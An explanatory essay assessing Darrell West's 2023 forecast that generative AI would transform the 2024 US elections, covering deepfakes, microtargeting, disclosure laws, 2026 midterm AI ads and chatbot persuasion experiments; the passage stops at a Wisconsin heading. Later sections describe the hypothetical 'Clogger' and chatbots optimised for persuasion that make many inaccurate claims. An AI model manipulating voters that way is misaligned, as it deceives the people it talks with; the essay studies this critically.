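# Darrell West's 2023 forecast that AI would transform the 2024 elections

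## What West predicted in May 2023

In May 2023 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*. The short commentary, written eighteen months before the presidential election, is about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. West expected this software to speed up campaigning, help candidates find and persuade undecided voters, and let anyone produce disinformation, with few rules to restrain any of it. West directed Governance Studies at Brookings and worked mainly on artificial intelligence, robotics and the future of work, according to the notes to West's *TechTank* podcast (2023), which returned to the subject in June.

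A campaign video prompted West's forecast. On 25 April 2023 President Joe Biden announced that he was running for re-election, and about an hour later the Republican National Committee (RNC) released a 30-second video attacking him. The Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden's reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023) describes invented news reports playing over AI-made pictures of a second Biden term: China invades Taiwan, 500 regional banks have closed, migrants cross a river into the United States, and troops stand outside San Francisco, which crime and fentanyl have shut down. Small white text in a corner reads "Built entirely with AI imagery". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Enters Political Arena* calls the video the first national campaign advertisement made entirely of AI-generated images.

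One Republican operative told the Anchorage Daily News that real footage would have made the video stronger, and Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, said the party could have made it without AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues judged in *Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election* (2023) that the video fooled no one, since viewers were unlikely to think its scenes showed the present day.

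The public had gained easy access to such tools only in the previous year or so. ChatGPT and Google's Bard wrote fluent text on request. Midjourney made pictures, and people used it that spring to fake scenes of police detaining Donald Trump and of Pope Francis in a puffy white coat. In Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023), Shannon Bond also described a song with the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Some voice-cloning tools needed only a minute of recorded speech, according to *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most AI-made videos were short and less lifelike than the still images. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that only about a quarter of American adults had used ChatGPT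 by July 2023, though the share was over 40 percent among those under 30.

A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A *cheap fake* misleads without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from India in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. *Misinformation* is any false information, and *disinformation* is false information spread to deceive.

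### The four premises

West began by predicting that politicians could use generative AI to respond to events faster, perhaps in minutes rather than hours or days. He said the software would scan the internet, work out a strategy and produce a speech, press release, joke or video, so campaigns would not have to pay for consultants and videographers.

West's evidence for this was the RNC video, which supports his claim less than he suggested. He wrote that the party "simply asked the tool" for a video of a dystopian future. But *U.S. Politics Goes Generative* reports that human writers produced the script and voice actors read the news reports, though its source for the script is an anonymous person who spoke to Vice. The video's quick release is also weak evidence of how long it took to make. Everybody expected Biden to run, and Engadget's *Republicans attack Biden with a fully AI-generated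 ad* points out that it was no great surprise that the party had attack ads waiting.

The second premise concerns *microtargeting*, the use of personal data to choose which voters see a message and to tailor it to them. West cited an April 2023 poll in which only six percent of Americans were undecided, and campaigns do not want to spend money on people who have already made up their minds. Commercial data brokers sell detailed records of what people read, watch and buy and how they behave politically. West argued that campaigns would use AI to analyse those records, find undecided voters and send each one the message that would decide their vote. West also mentioned that campaigns might target the other side's supporters to discourage them from voting. The premise combines two claims, that AI can find persuadable people and that it can write messages that persuade them, and the first could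 be true even if the second is not.

West also predicted that AI would "democratize disinformation" by letting members of the public make convincing false material, even if they had no skill in coding or video editing and didn't work for a troll farm (an organisation that pays people to post deceptive or inflammatory messages). West wrote that emotions run high in a close election, which gives partisans a reason to spread falsehoods about the other side, and that others can make money from people's anger over immigration, abortion or the economy.

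The last premise is that there were few legal barriers. American courts protect campaign speech even when it is false, and defamation suits against candidates are rare and work only for people who can afford to pursue them. Nobody had to disclose the use of AI in a campaign video. West praised the RNC for doing so voluntarily and doubted that others would follow. This account was broadly accurate, but West left out that Texas and California already had laws against deepfakes of candidates, as Michigan Public reported in April.

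West concluded from these premises that the 2024 election might come down to tens of thousands of voters in a few states, so anything that nudged people one way or the other could decide it.

Whether AI could swing a close race depends on how strongly a message affects voters and how many of them it reaches, and West estimated neither. Suppose a candidate trails by 20,000 votes in one state. Each supporter of the opponent who switches sides narrows the gap by two, so slightly more than 10,000 switches would reverse the result. If a fake video changes the vote of one in every thousand of those supporters who watch it, more than ten million of them would have to watch it. If it changes one in a hundred, about a million would be enough. The opposing campaign can also use the same software to move votes the other way.

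### How firm the forecast was

The title says that AI "will transform" the elections. West was as firm in parts of the text, writing that AI "will enable" campaigns to pursue particular voting blocs and that it "will be impossible" for voters to tell real appeals from fake ones. He was more careful elsewhere, writing that the new tools "could" have a profound impact, that response times "may" drop, and that AI "likely" will democratize disinformation. He also conceded in the opening paragraph that it was uncertain how AI-made appeals would affect the election.

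For the most part, West was confident about how people would use AI but cautious about the effects. The main exception is targeting, where the commentary predicts messages that will help undecided voters reach their final decisions. He was still firm on this in January 2024, when he told Katie Couric Media for *How A.I. Could Sway the 2024 Election* that the technology would identify the best way to reach such voters and the issues that might move them. On disinformation, the language was still cautious in October 2024, when the introduction to a Brookings podcast with West, *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections*, warned that deepfakes "could alter the outcome in many elections".

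The commentary gives no probability, no threshold for what counts as transformation, and no date for judging the forecast. West returned to the subject in a November 2024 commentary, after the result was known. The forecast's firmest wording would be wrong if AI did not change the elections profoundly, but its most hedged wording is consistent with almost any outcome.

### Capability, use and effect

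A fairer way to test each premise is to check whether AI could do what it describes, whether people used AI for that purpose, and whether that use changed what voters believed or did. The third question requires a comparison, because the *persuasive effect* of a message is the difference in attitude or vote between people who received it and a comparable group who did not. Counting fakes or their views doesn't measure that difference.

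| Premise | Capability | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant responses | AI produces a usable speech, picture or video within minutes of an event | Campaigns publish such material in reply to events | Voters who see the replies think or vote differently from similar voters who do not |
| Precise targeting | AI picks out undecided voters from personal data and writes messages to fit them | Campaigns send undecided voters messages of this kind | Fitted messages move those voters more than a general message does |
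| Democratized disinformation | People without technical skill can make convincing fakes | Many such people make and spread them | Voters believe the fakes and vote differently, or stay at home |
| Few guardrails | AI-made material can pass for real | Campaigns use AI without disclosing it, and no rule stops them | Voters misled by undisclosed material would have acted differently had they known |

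A prediction can pass the first two tests, that AI could do something and that somebody did it, and still fail the third, that it affected voting. In May 2023, an Associated Press article by David Klepper and Ali Swenson, carried by KSL as *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters*, listed some scenarios that worried experts, including automated phone calls in a candidate's voice that gave voters the wrong date. Something similar happened before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, when voters received a recorded call in which an AI clone of Biden's voice asked them not to vote. In their 2024 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call its impact unclear, since it depended on people believing that the president had personally phoned to ask them not to vote.

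### Other forecasts of 2023

Some writers were much more alarmed than West that year. In June the political scientist Archon Fung and the law professor Lawrence Lessig imagined a machine named Clogger in Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. Clogger would write individual messages for each voter and use reinforcement learning (trial and error with feedback) to identify which ones change votes. It would converse with millions of people at once, with no regard for truth, and some of its messages might not be political. If one party used such a machine, the other would have to use one too, and the party with the better machine might win the presidency.

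Fung and Lessig's scenario takes West's second premise to its extreme and adds a mechanism. But ballots are secret, so Clogger could never observe the votes it was trying to change and would have to learn from clicks, replies or surveys. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied to Fung and Lessig that people had voiced the same fear about television, radio and targeted digital advertising, but research on direct mail, television and digital ads had generally found persuasive effects close to zero.

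Kapoor and Narayanan had doubted the disinformation forecasts since March 2023, when LLaMA, a capable language model that Meta had meant only for researchers, leaked. They observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* that slightly weaker models had been public for years without documented malicious use, apart from a research study. They acknowledged that they might be wrong, and thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from such models, which is the point on which they are closest to Fung and Lessig.

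They made the argument more fully in June, in their Knight Institute essay on social media. Making a falsehood is easy with or without AI, they wrote, and generative AI does nothing to help with the hard part, which is getting it in front of people. Their example was an AI-made picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have worked as well. It spread because the hoaxer's Twitter account had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed it on.

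In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that more supply would increase neither demand nor the time people have to read. False stories were already abundant and free, yet the average internet user saw very few. A small group of very active users accounted for most of the consumption, and those users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

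They argued that better fakes would not help much either, because most people get their news from a handful of familiar outlets and AI can improve reliable journalism too. Since reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. They also doubted the effect of personalised messages, because language models held no direct information about individual users and the effects of microtargeting were often small and varied with the context. They thought the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made, owed more to partisanship and prior trust than to technology, and pointed out that Trump had questioned the genuine "Access Hollywood" tape years earlier.

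A small average effect would not refute West's conclusion, because his argument requires only a small effect in a very close race. The stronger objection is that false stories may mostly reach committed partisans and miss the undecided voters on whom his argument depends, although the stories might still affect whether partisans turn out. Simon, Altay and Mercier drew mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and did not rule out larger harm elsewhere.

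Sceptics could point to the 2020 presidential election, in which malicious deepfakes played almost no part despite similar warnings. João Paulo Meneses collected those warnings in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021). Senator Marco Rubio had said that an enemy who once needed aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons now needed only a realistic fake video. Another warning, almost the same as West's later one, was that with so few people undecided, influencing a handful at the margins could sway the result. Meneses attributes the small role of deepfakes to the platforms' new policies against manipulated media, laws in California and Texas, the difficulty of making a good deepfake and greater public awareness, but cautions that the same combination might not work again. By the middle of 2023 the tools had become cheap and easy to use, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan, YouTube, Instagram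 and other platforms had rolled back their protections against misinformation.

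## AI-made campaign material and the rules on disclosing it

Republican presidential campaigns were using AI-made material against each other within weeks of West's commentary. On 5 June 2023 the campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted a video on Twitter criticising Donald Trump for keeping on Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on Covid-19. One frame showed six pictures of Trump with Fauci. Three were real photographs, and the other three, which showed Trump hugging Fauci, were AI-made. In July Never Back Down, a political action committee that supported DeSantis, ran a television advertisement in Iowa in which an AI clone of Trump's voice read out his social media post attacking the state's governor, Kim Reynolds.

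Neither group told viewers that it had used AI, which is what West expected. The Iowa advertisement does little to support his prediction about speed, since it came out about a week after Trump's post.

### How American campaigns used AI in 2024

Most of the detailed evidence on AI in everyday campaign work comes from the Democratic side. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, surveyed campaigns and allied organisations after the election. Its *Takeaways from our 2024 Election Tech Survey* reports that most campaigns used AI to generate content, write to donors and plan events. Few used it for data analysis, predictive modelling or engaging with voters in real time. Only 5 percent of respondents said their organisation prohibited AI, but in many cases staff were trying out tools on their own. Higher Ground Labs' *2024 Political Tech Landscape Report* describes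 most of these efforts as experimental, with full adoption "at the margins". Jackson and Harper's *Promise and Peril* (2025) likewise calls this generative AI's "experimental debut" in American campaigns.

Nobody appears to have measured whether response times fell to minutes. The nearest evidence is in Higher Ground Labs' *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report*, which credits the tools the investor supported with saving 21,000 hours and $16 million. AAPI Victory Alliance, one of the groups it supported, reportedly saved Asian American and Pacific Islander organisations more than 3,500 hours in detecting disinformation and sending rapid-response content. These are the investor's figures for its own programme, and a team can save thousands of staff hours without responding to any particular event sooner.

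ChatGPT could already draft a press release in under a minute when West made his forecast. But a campaign also has to decide whether to respond, check the facts and get the candidate's approval, and faster drafting doesn't shorten those steps.

West also expected campaigns to manage without highly paid consultants. The best example is Jason Palmer, a little-known candidate who beat Biden in the Democratic caucus in American Samoa in March 2024. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't* attributes his win at least partly to his AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. However, the vote was 51 to 40, and such a small contest is weak evidence about a presidential campaign.

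Mike Nellis, the Democratic consultant behind the AI fundraising-email tool Quiller, rated AI's overall impact in 2024 at "a two or a three out of 10" in Campaigns & Elections' *Why This Wasn't an AI Election for Campaigns*. He said adoption was low because people were afraid of the technology. Because Nellis had a product to sell, his low rating is more credible than his praise for what Quiller did for its clients. He also said that some Democratic municipal officials could not have run an email programme without Quiller. In such cases AI did work that the candidate could not otherwise have afforded, so no consultant lost a contract to it.

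Max Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) in which 83 percent of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports that AI's role in 2024 had a net rating of plus 23 points among daily users and minus 56 among people who did not use AI.

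### Open use in Indonesia, India and Pakistan

Some of the most prominent campaign uses of AI in 2024 were outside the United States, and the campaigns were open about them. For Indonesia's February election, Prabowo Subianto's campaign used an AI image generator to make a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, which it put on billboards, stickers and social media. Prabowo was a former general whom activists accused of human rights abuses in the 1990s, and the campaign wanted to give him a gentler image among young voters, many of whom had no memory of his military career. He won with about 58 percent of the vote, but his running mate was the outgoing president's son, so the result does not show what the cartoon contributed.

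Indian parties used AI mainly to reach more people in more languages. Politicians authorised firms to clone their voices and faces for calls and videos that greeted party workers or voters by name. In December 2023, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke in Hindi in Varanasi while AI software translated the speech into Tamil for part of the audience. In Tamil Nadu, the governing party showed an AI-generated video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praising his son's government. Karunanidhi could not have agreed to the video, but the audience knew he was dead.

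In Pakistan, former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison and could not campaign, so his party used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches based on notes he passed to his lawyers. It did this first at an online rally in December 2023 and again after the February election. The party told listeners that the voice was AI-made.

The interviews in *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, help explain this openness. The researchers spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India who made such material, and to fact-checkers, journalists and officials in India and Taiwan who tried to counter deceptive uses. The Indian creators mostly aimed to persuade people, and less to deceive them, and they often made the use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The interviews may understate deception, since people have reason not to admit to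 it. Even so, they point to a weakness in West's fourth premise, that campaigns would avoid disclosure unless a rule forced them. Viewers can recognise a cartoon or a new speech by a dead politician as artificial without a label, and a campaign that wants credit for being inventive may want them to.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

Texas and California passed laws against candidate deepfakes in 2019, and many other states followed soon after West's commentary. Just before the 2024 election, more than a dozen states had laws requiring campaigns to disclose AI in advertising, according to Digiday.

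A typical law requires a visible or audible notice on realistic AI-made material that falsely shows a candidate doing or saying something. WashU Law's *Political Media* quotes the wording California prescribes for political committees: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Minnesota instead bans spreading unauthorised deepfakes of a candidate with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, even if they are labelled.

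These laws leave large gaps. FiftyPlusOne notes that many of the restrictions begin only 60 or 90 days before an election. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, many also apply to campaigns but not to ordinary social media users, whom West expected to "democratize disinformation".

Federal agencies did less. In February 2024, after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one in an automated call. The ruling doesn't apply to television advertisements or online videos. The FCC later proposed a rule requiring broadcasters to announce AI content in political advertisements, but had not adopted it by election day.

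In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, rejected a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen for a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertising. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That narrow ban stops a candidate from damaging an opponent by pretending to speak on the opponent's behalf, but it doesn't require campaigns to label AI-made material.

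Google and Meta had also begun requiring political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content before the 2024 primaries ended. West's statement that nobody had to disclose was therefore out of date in many places by November 2024, though it remained true of federal election law.

West was right about the courts. In September 2024 California enacted a law against spreading deceptive AI-made election material and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign advertisements, sued. In October a federal judge blocked most of the first law, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He struck that law down in August 2025. He also struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites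 from liability for what their users post. The ruling protected a private citizen's satire in the way West had described for candidates.

Still, courts have not ended state regulation. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that a court also struck down a Hawaii law on First Amendment grounds, but counts 29 states that still regulate election deepfakes. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver cites a June 2026 count of 31 by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Of those, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes outright. Requiring a label seems to be the safest course for a legislature, but in many states it allows a fabricated advertisement to keep running. There is still no federal labeling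 requirement.

### Whether laws and labels changed behaviour

There is little evidence that these laws changed what campaigns do. Researchers at New York University's CSMaP looked for AI-made advertisements from 2024 in the public archives that Meta and Google keep. The companies had left the AI labels out of the searchable data, so the researchers had to look through the advertisements by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", according to *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*. They found 71 examples of AI use, many of which the national press had already covered. This kind of search cannot show how many advertisers broke the rules or whether a law deterred any campaign from using AI.

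States have also had little practice enforcing disclosure rules. Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026, according to OPB (2026). In New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and discuss politics in unflattering ways. Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but nothing mentioned AI, although state law required a notice. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint about his advertisements in August 2026, and in late September the press was still reporting on videos without the notice.

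Campaigns have a reason to leave off AI disclaimers. In a 2024 experiment, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people political advertisements with and without the disclaimers, which lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the advertisement. A law requiring disclaimers therefore puts campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage, unless the others also comply because they expect to be caught if they don't.

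Public disapproval may discourage some deceptive AI material that the laws do not prevent. Greenwood reports that 95 percent of likely voters surveyed by the consultants' association's foundation called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Yet in the Texas Senate race that year, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an advertisement showing an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

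### The 2026 midterms

Paxton's advertisement was one of a fast-growing number made with AI. By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI, with spending of about $20 million. By 11 October it had found 220, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending at more than $137 million. Over 70 percent of the advertisements did not disclose the use of AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and reported that 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

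The comparison with 2024 is inexact because the Wesleyan researchers' figure for that cycle is probably too low. They found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements, but Politico reported in July 2023 that Never Back Down was spending at least $1 million on its advertisement with Trump's cloned voice. Even if the true amount was $2 million, spending rose more than ninetyfold.

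The real share of AI advertisements without a label may be higher than 70 percent. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the researchers found advertisements through news reports, their own viewing and searches for AI disclaimers, and those searches make labelled advertisements easier to find. But many of the unlabelled ones were probably legal. Some states have no disclosure law, and a law on candidate deepfakes would not cover the advertisements in the count that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake.

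By 2026, campaigns were using AI much as West had described, mostly without disclosing it. Republicans told Axios for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI-generated advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, which is close to West's argument about cost. This evidence does not show that campaigns responded to events within minutes.

West was arguably early in predicting the use of AI in advertising, and there are two explanations for the delay. Greenwood points to tools that became more abundant, easier to use and more precise after 2024, which would mean that West overestimated the software available that year. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the video tools had been around for a couple of years, but campaigns held back because they worried about ethics and their own voters' reactions. This suggests that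 West overestimated how willing campaigns were to use the tools. Nellis's remark about frightened practitioners fits Ridout's explanation better, though both explanations could be true.

West's forecast was about 2024, so the midterms cannot make it correct. His Brookings commentary discussed "the coming year" and called that year particularly worrisome because rules were lacking. Anyone who had planned for 2024 on that basis would have expected far more AI advertising than appeared. If later elections counted, the prediction could hardly fail, because campaigns eventually adopt most cheap ways of making advertisements. Conditions had also changed by 2026 in ways West did not foresee, including a White House that regularly posted AI-generated images and, according to Axios, set the tone for Republican campaigns. The $187 million figure also measures only the use of AI.

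## Targeting and persuading undecided voters

In the Brookings commentary, West predicted that AI would find undecided voters and give each one "the exact message" that would settle their vote. The claims that AI would find voters, tailor messages and persuade people each need separate evidence, because a general message can persuade people the campaign knows nothing about.

The commentary's figure of six percent undecided comes from Emerson College Polling's *A Decade Later, Many Attitudes Surrounding Gun Policy Remain the Same*, a national survey of 1,100 registered voters on 24 and 25 April 2023. Offered a choice between Biden and Trump, 43 percent picked Biden, 41 percent Trump, 10 percent wanted someone else and 6 percent were undecided. The margin of error was 2.9 points, and six percent of the sample is about 66 people. In January 2024, West told Katie Couric Media that the undecided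 could be "5, 6, or 7 percent". A poll like this does not show how many people a message could persuade, because some undecided respondents never vote and some who want another candidate end up choosing one of the main two.

### Finding the undecided

Campaigns could already do much of this without generative AI. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, started with 31 million registered voters in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It used statistical models to select people with middling scores for support of Trump and likelihood of voting, and later added a filter for low political attention or education. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) describe this selection and measure the advertising's effects in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

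Such scores are guesses. Party registration was missing for 72 percent of the people in the study, and a middling score can mean either that a voter is undecided or that data about them are limited. Language models might improve these guesses. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that they can infer political preferences from a single tweet, but inferring a preference differs from detecting that someone has none. Researchers have mostly tested the messages, using participants from survey panels, rather than methods for finding undecided voters.

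### Whether a tailored message works better

The most direct test of West's "exact message" is Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They recruited 8,587 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked for personal details such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four policy issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to one to nine of their own details, and others read one tailored to incorrect details. A third group read a general argument written without personal data, and a control group read nothing.

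The general argument raised support for the policy by 6.20 percentage points compared with the control group, and the correctly tailored one raised it by 4.83 points. The 1.37-point difference could be due to chance. Arguments tailored to the wrong details raised support by 3.12 points. Giving GPT-4 more details made no measurable difference, and on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored argument did significantly worse than the general one.

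Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument may depend more on the issue than on the reader, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group. Their test gave microtargeting an advantage, since participants supplied their own details and a campaign has to buy or guess them. It also put microtargeting at a disadvantage, because GPT-4 had no information about what people read, watched or bought, the data West had in mind. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed with two critics that the experiment does not rule out an advantage from personalisation, since it tested one model with one kind of prompt.

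Later experiments mostly produced similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. They tried three kinds of personalisation, including giving the chatbot each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point.

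Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, however, found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that political ads were more effective when matched to readers' personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) that this advantage persisted when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite a large evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political traits helped, but only on some issues. Tailoring can therefore make messages more persuasive, but in the largest study its effect was far smaller than that of the conversation itself.

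### What campaign advertising achieves

It is easier to change someone's opinion about sanctions a minute after they read an argument than to change their vote for president. The usual reference on votes is Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2017 analysis of 49 field experiments, which tested campaign contact on voters during real elections. According to Aggarwal and colleagues' summary, campaign contact has very small effects on vote choice, most of them indistinguishable from zero. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites the same analysis for its estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 0.7 points, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

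One pollster objected that such experiments give voters too small a dose, like testing the health effects of potato chips by feeding people a single chip. The Acronym campaign answers this objection well because it spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Trump and for Biden, and people in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts the cost at $4.46 per voter. Aggarwal and colleagues compared about 1.7 million people in the treatment group with about 288,000 whom Acronym had deliberately left out.

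The advertising had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Each group contained slightly more than half a million people across five states, so these effects amount to roughly 2,000 more voters who leaned towards Biden and 1,500 fewer who leaned towards Trump. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results, but found larger effects, including one on overall turnout, when they used a different statistical method. Public records show whether people voted but not whom they chose, so the experiment could not measure whether the advertisements also changed anyone's preference.

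Evidence from the 2016 election gives some support to West's remark about discouraging the other side's supporters. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) used a browser tool to record the advertisements that thousands of consenting Americans saw in the six weeks before that election, then checked official turnout records. People who saw advertisements designed to keep them from voting were about 1.9 percent less likely to vote than similar people who did not. The study was not a randomized experiment, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed some of these advertisements at Black voters by choosing Facebook interest categories such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", which required no AI-written text.

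### Persuasion by conversation

Chatbots have produced larger effects than these. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to Vargiu and Nai, support for the favoured candidate rose by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100 after three rounds of messages, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

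Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 on this scale still supports the same candidate, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. Rand gives more useful figures in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, saying that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention. Nobody checked these stated intentions against actual votes.

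Hackenburg and colleagues investigated what makes chatbots persuasive. Their participants talked with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues, in contrast, found no clear gain from interaction. The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

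They also built something close to the "Clogger" machine that Fung and Lessig had imagined in 2023. They trained a model on survey answers and more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the model chose among at least 12 candidate replies. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but less than one point to that of the leading commercial models. It made a small open-source model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

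Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the best methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the study. About 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot. These figures concern policy issues, and participants had probably thought much less about many of them than about Trump.

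### Getting voters into a conversation

Vargiu and Nai write that AI persuasion works on a different scale from political advertising. But their estimate for advertising comes from field experiments, in which people can ignore the message, while the chatbot results come from participants recruited to have a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by testing both in the same surveys, with more than 10,000 participants.

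In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher after five weeks. In the second, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. A chatbot has no clear advantage over a good video when people have to pay attention to whichever one they are given.

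Outside a survey, a chatbot can reach only voters who are willing to talk to it, whereas an advertisement can play before a YouTube video whether or not the viewer wants it. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. When they offered a $1 payment, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, less than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Demand limits the reach of these chatbots, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued it does for misinformation.

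From these costs, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that an advertisement has only 1 percent of its survey effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and they chose it because field experiments usually find minimal effects. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 per voter, far less than chatbots. Chen and colleagues also treat a changed opinion on a policy as if it were a vote in both cost estimates.

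### A worked example: Wisconsin

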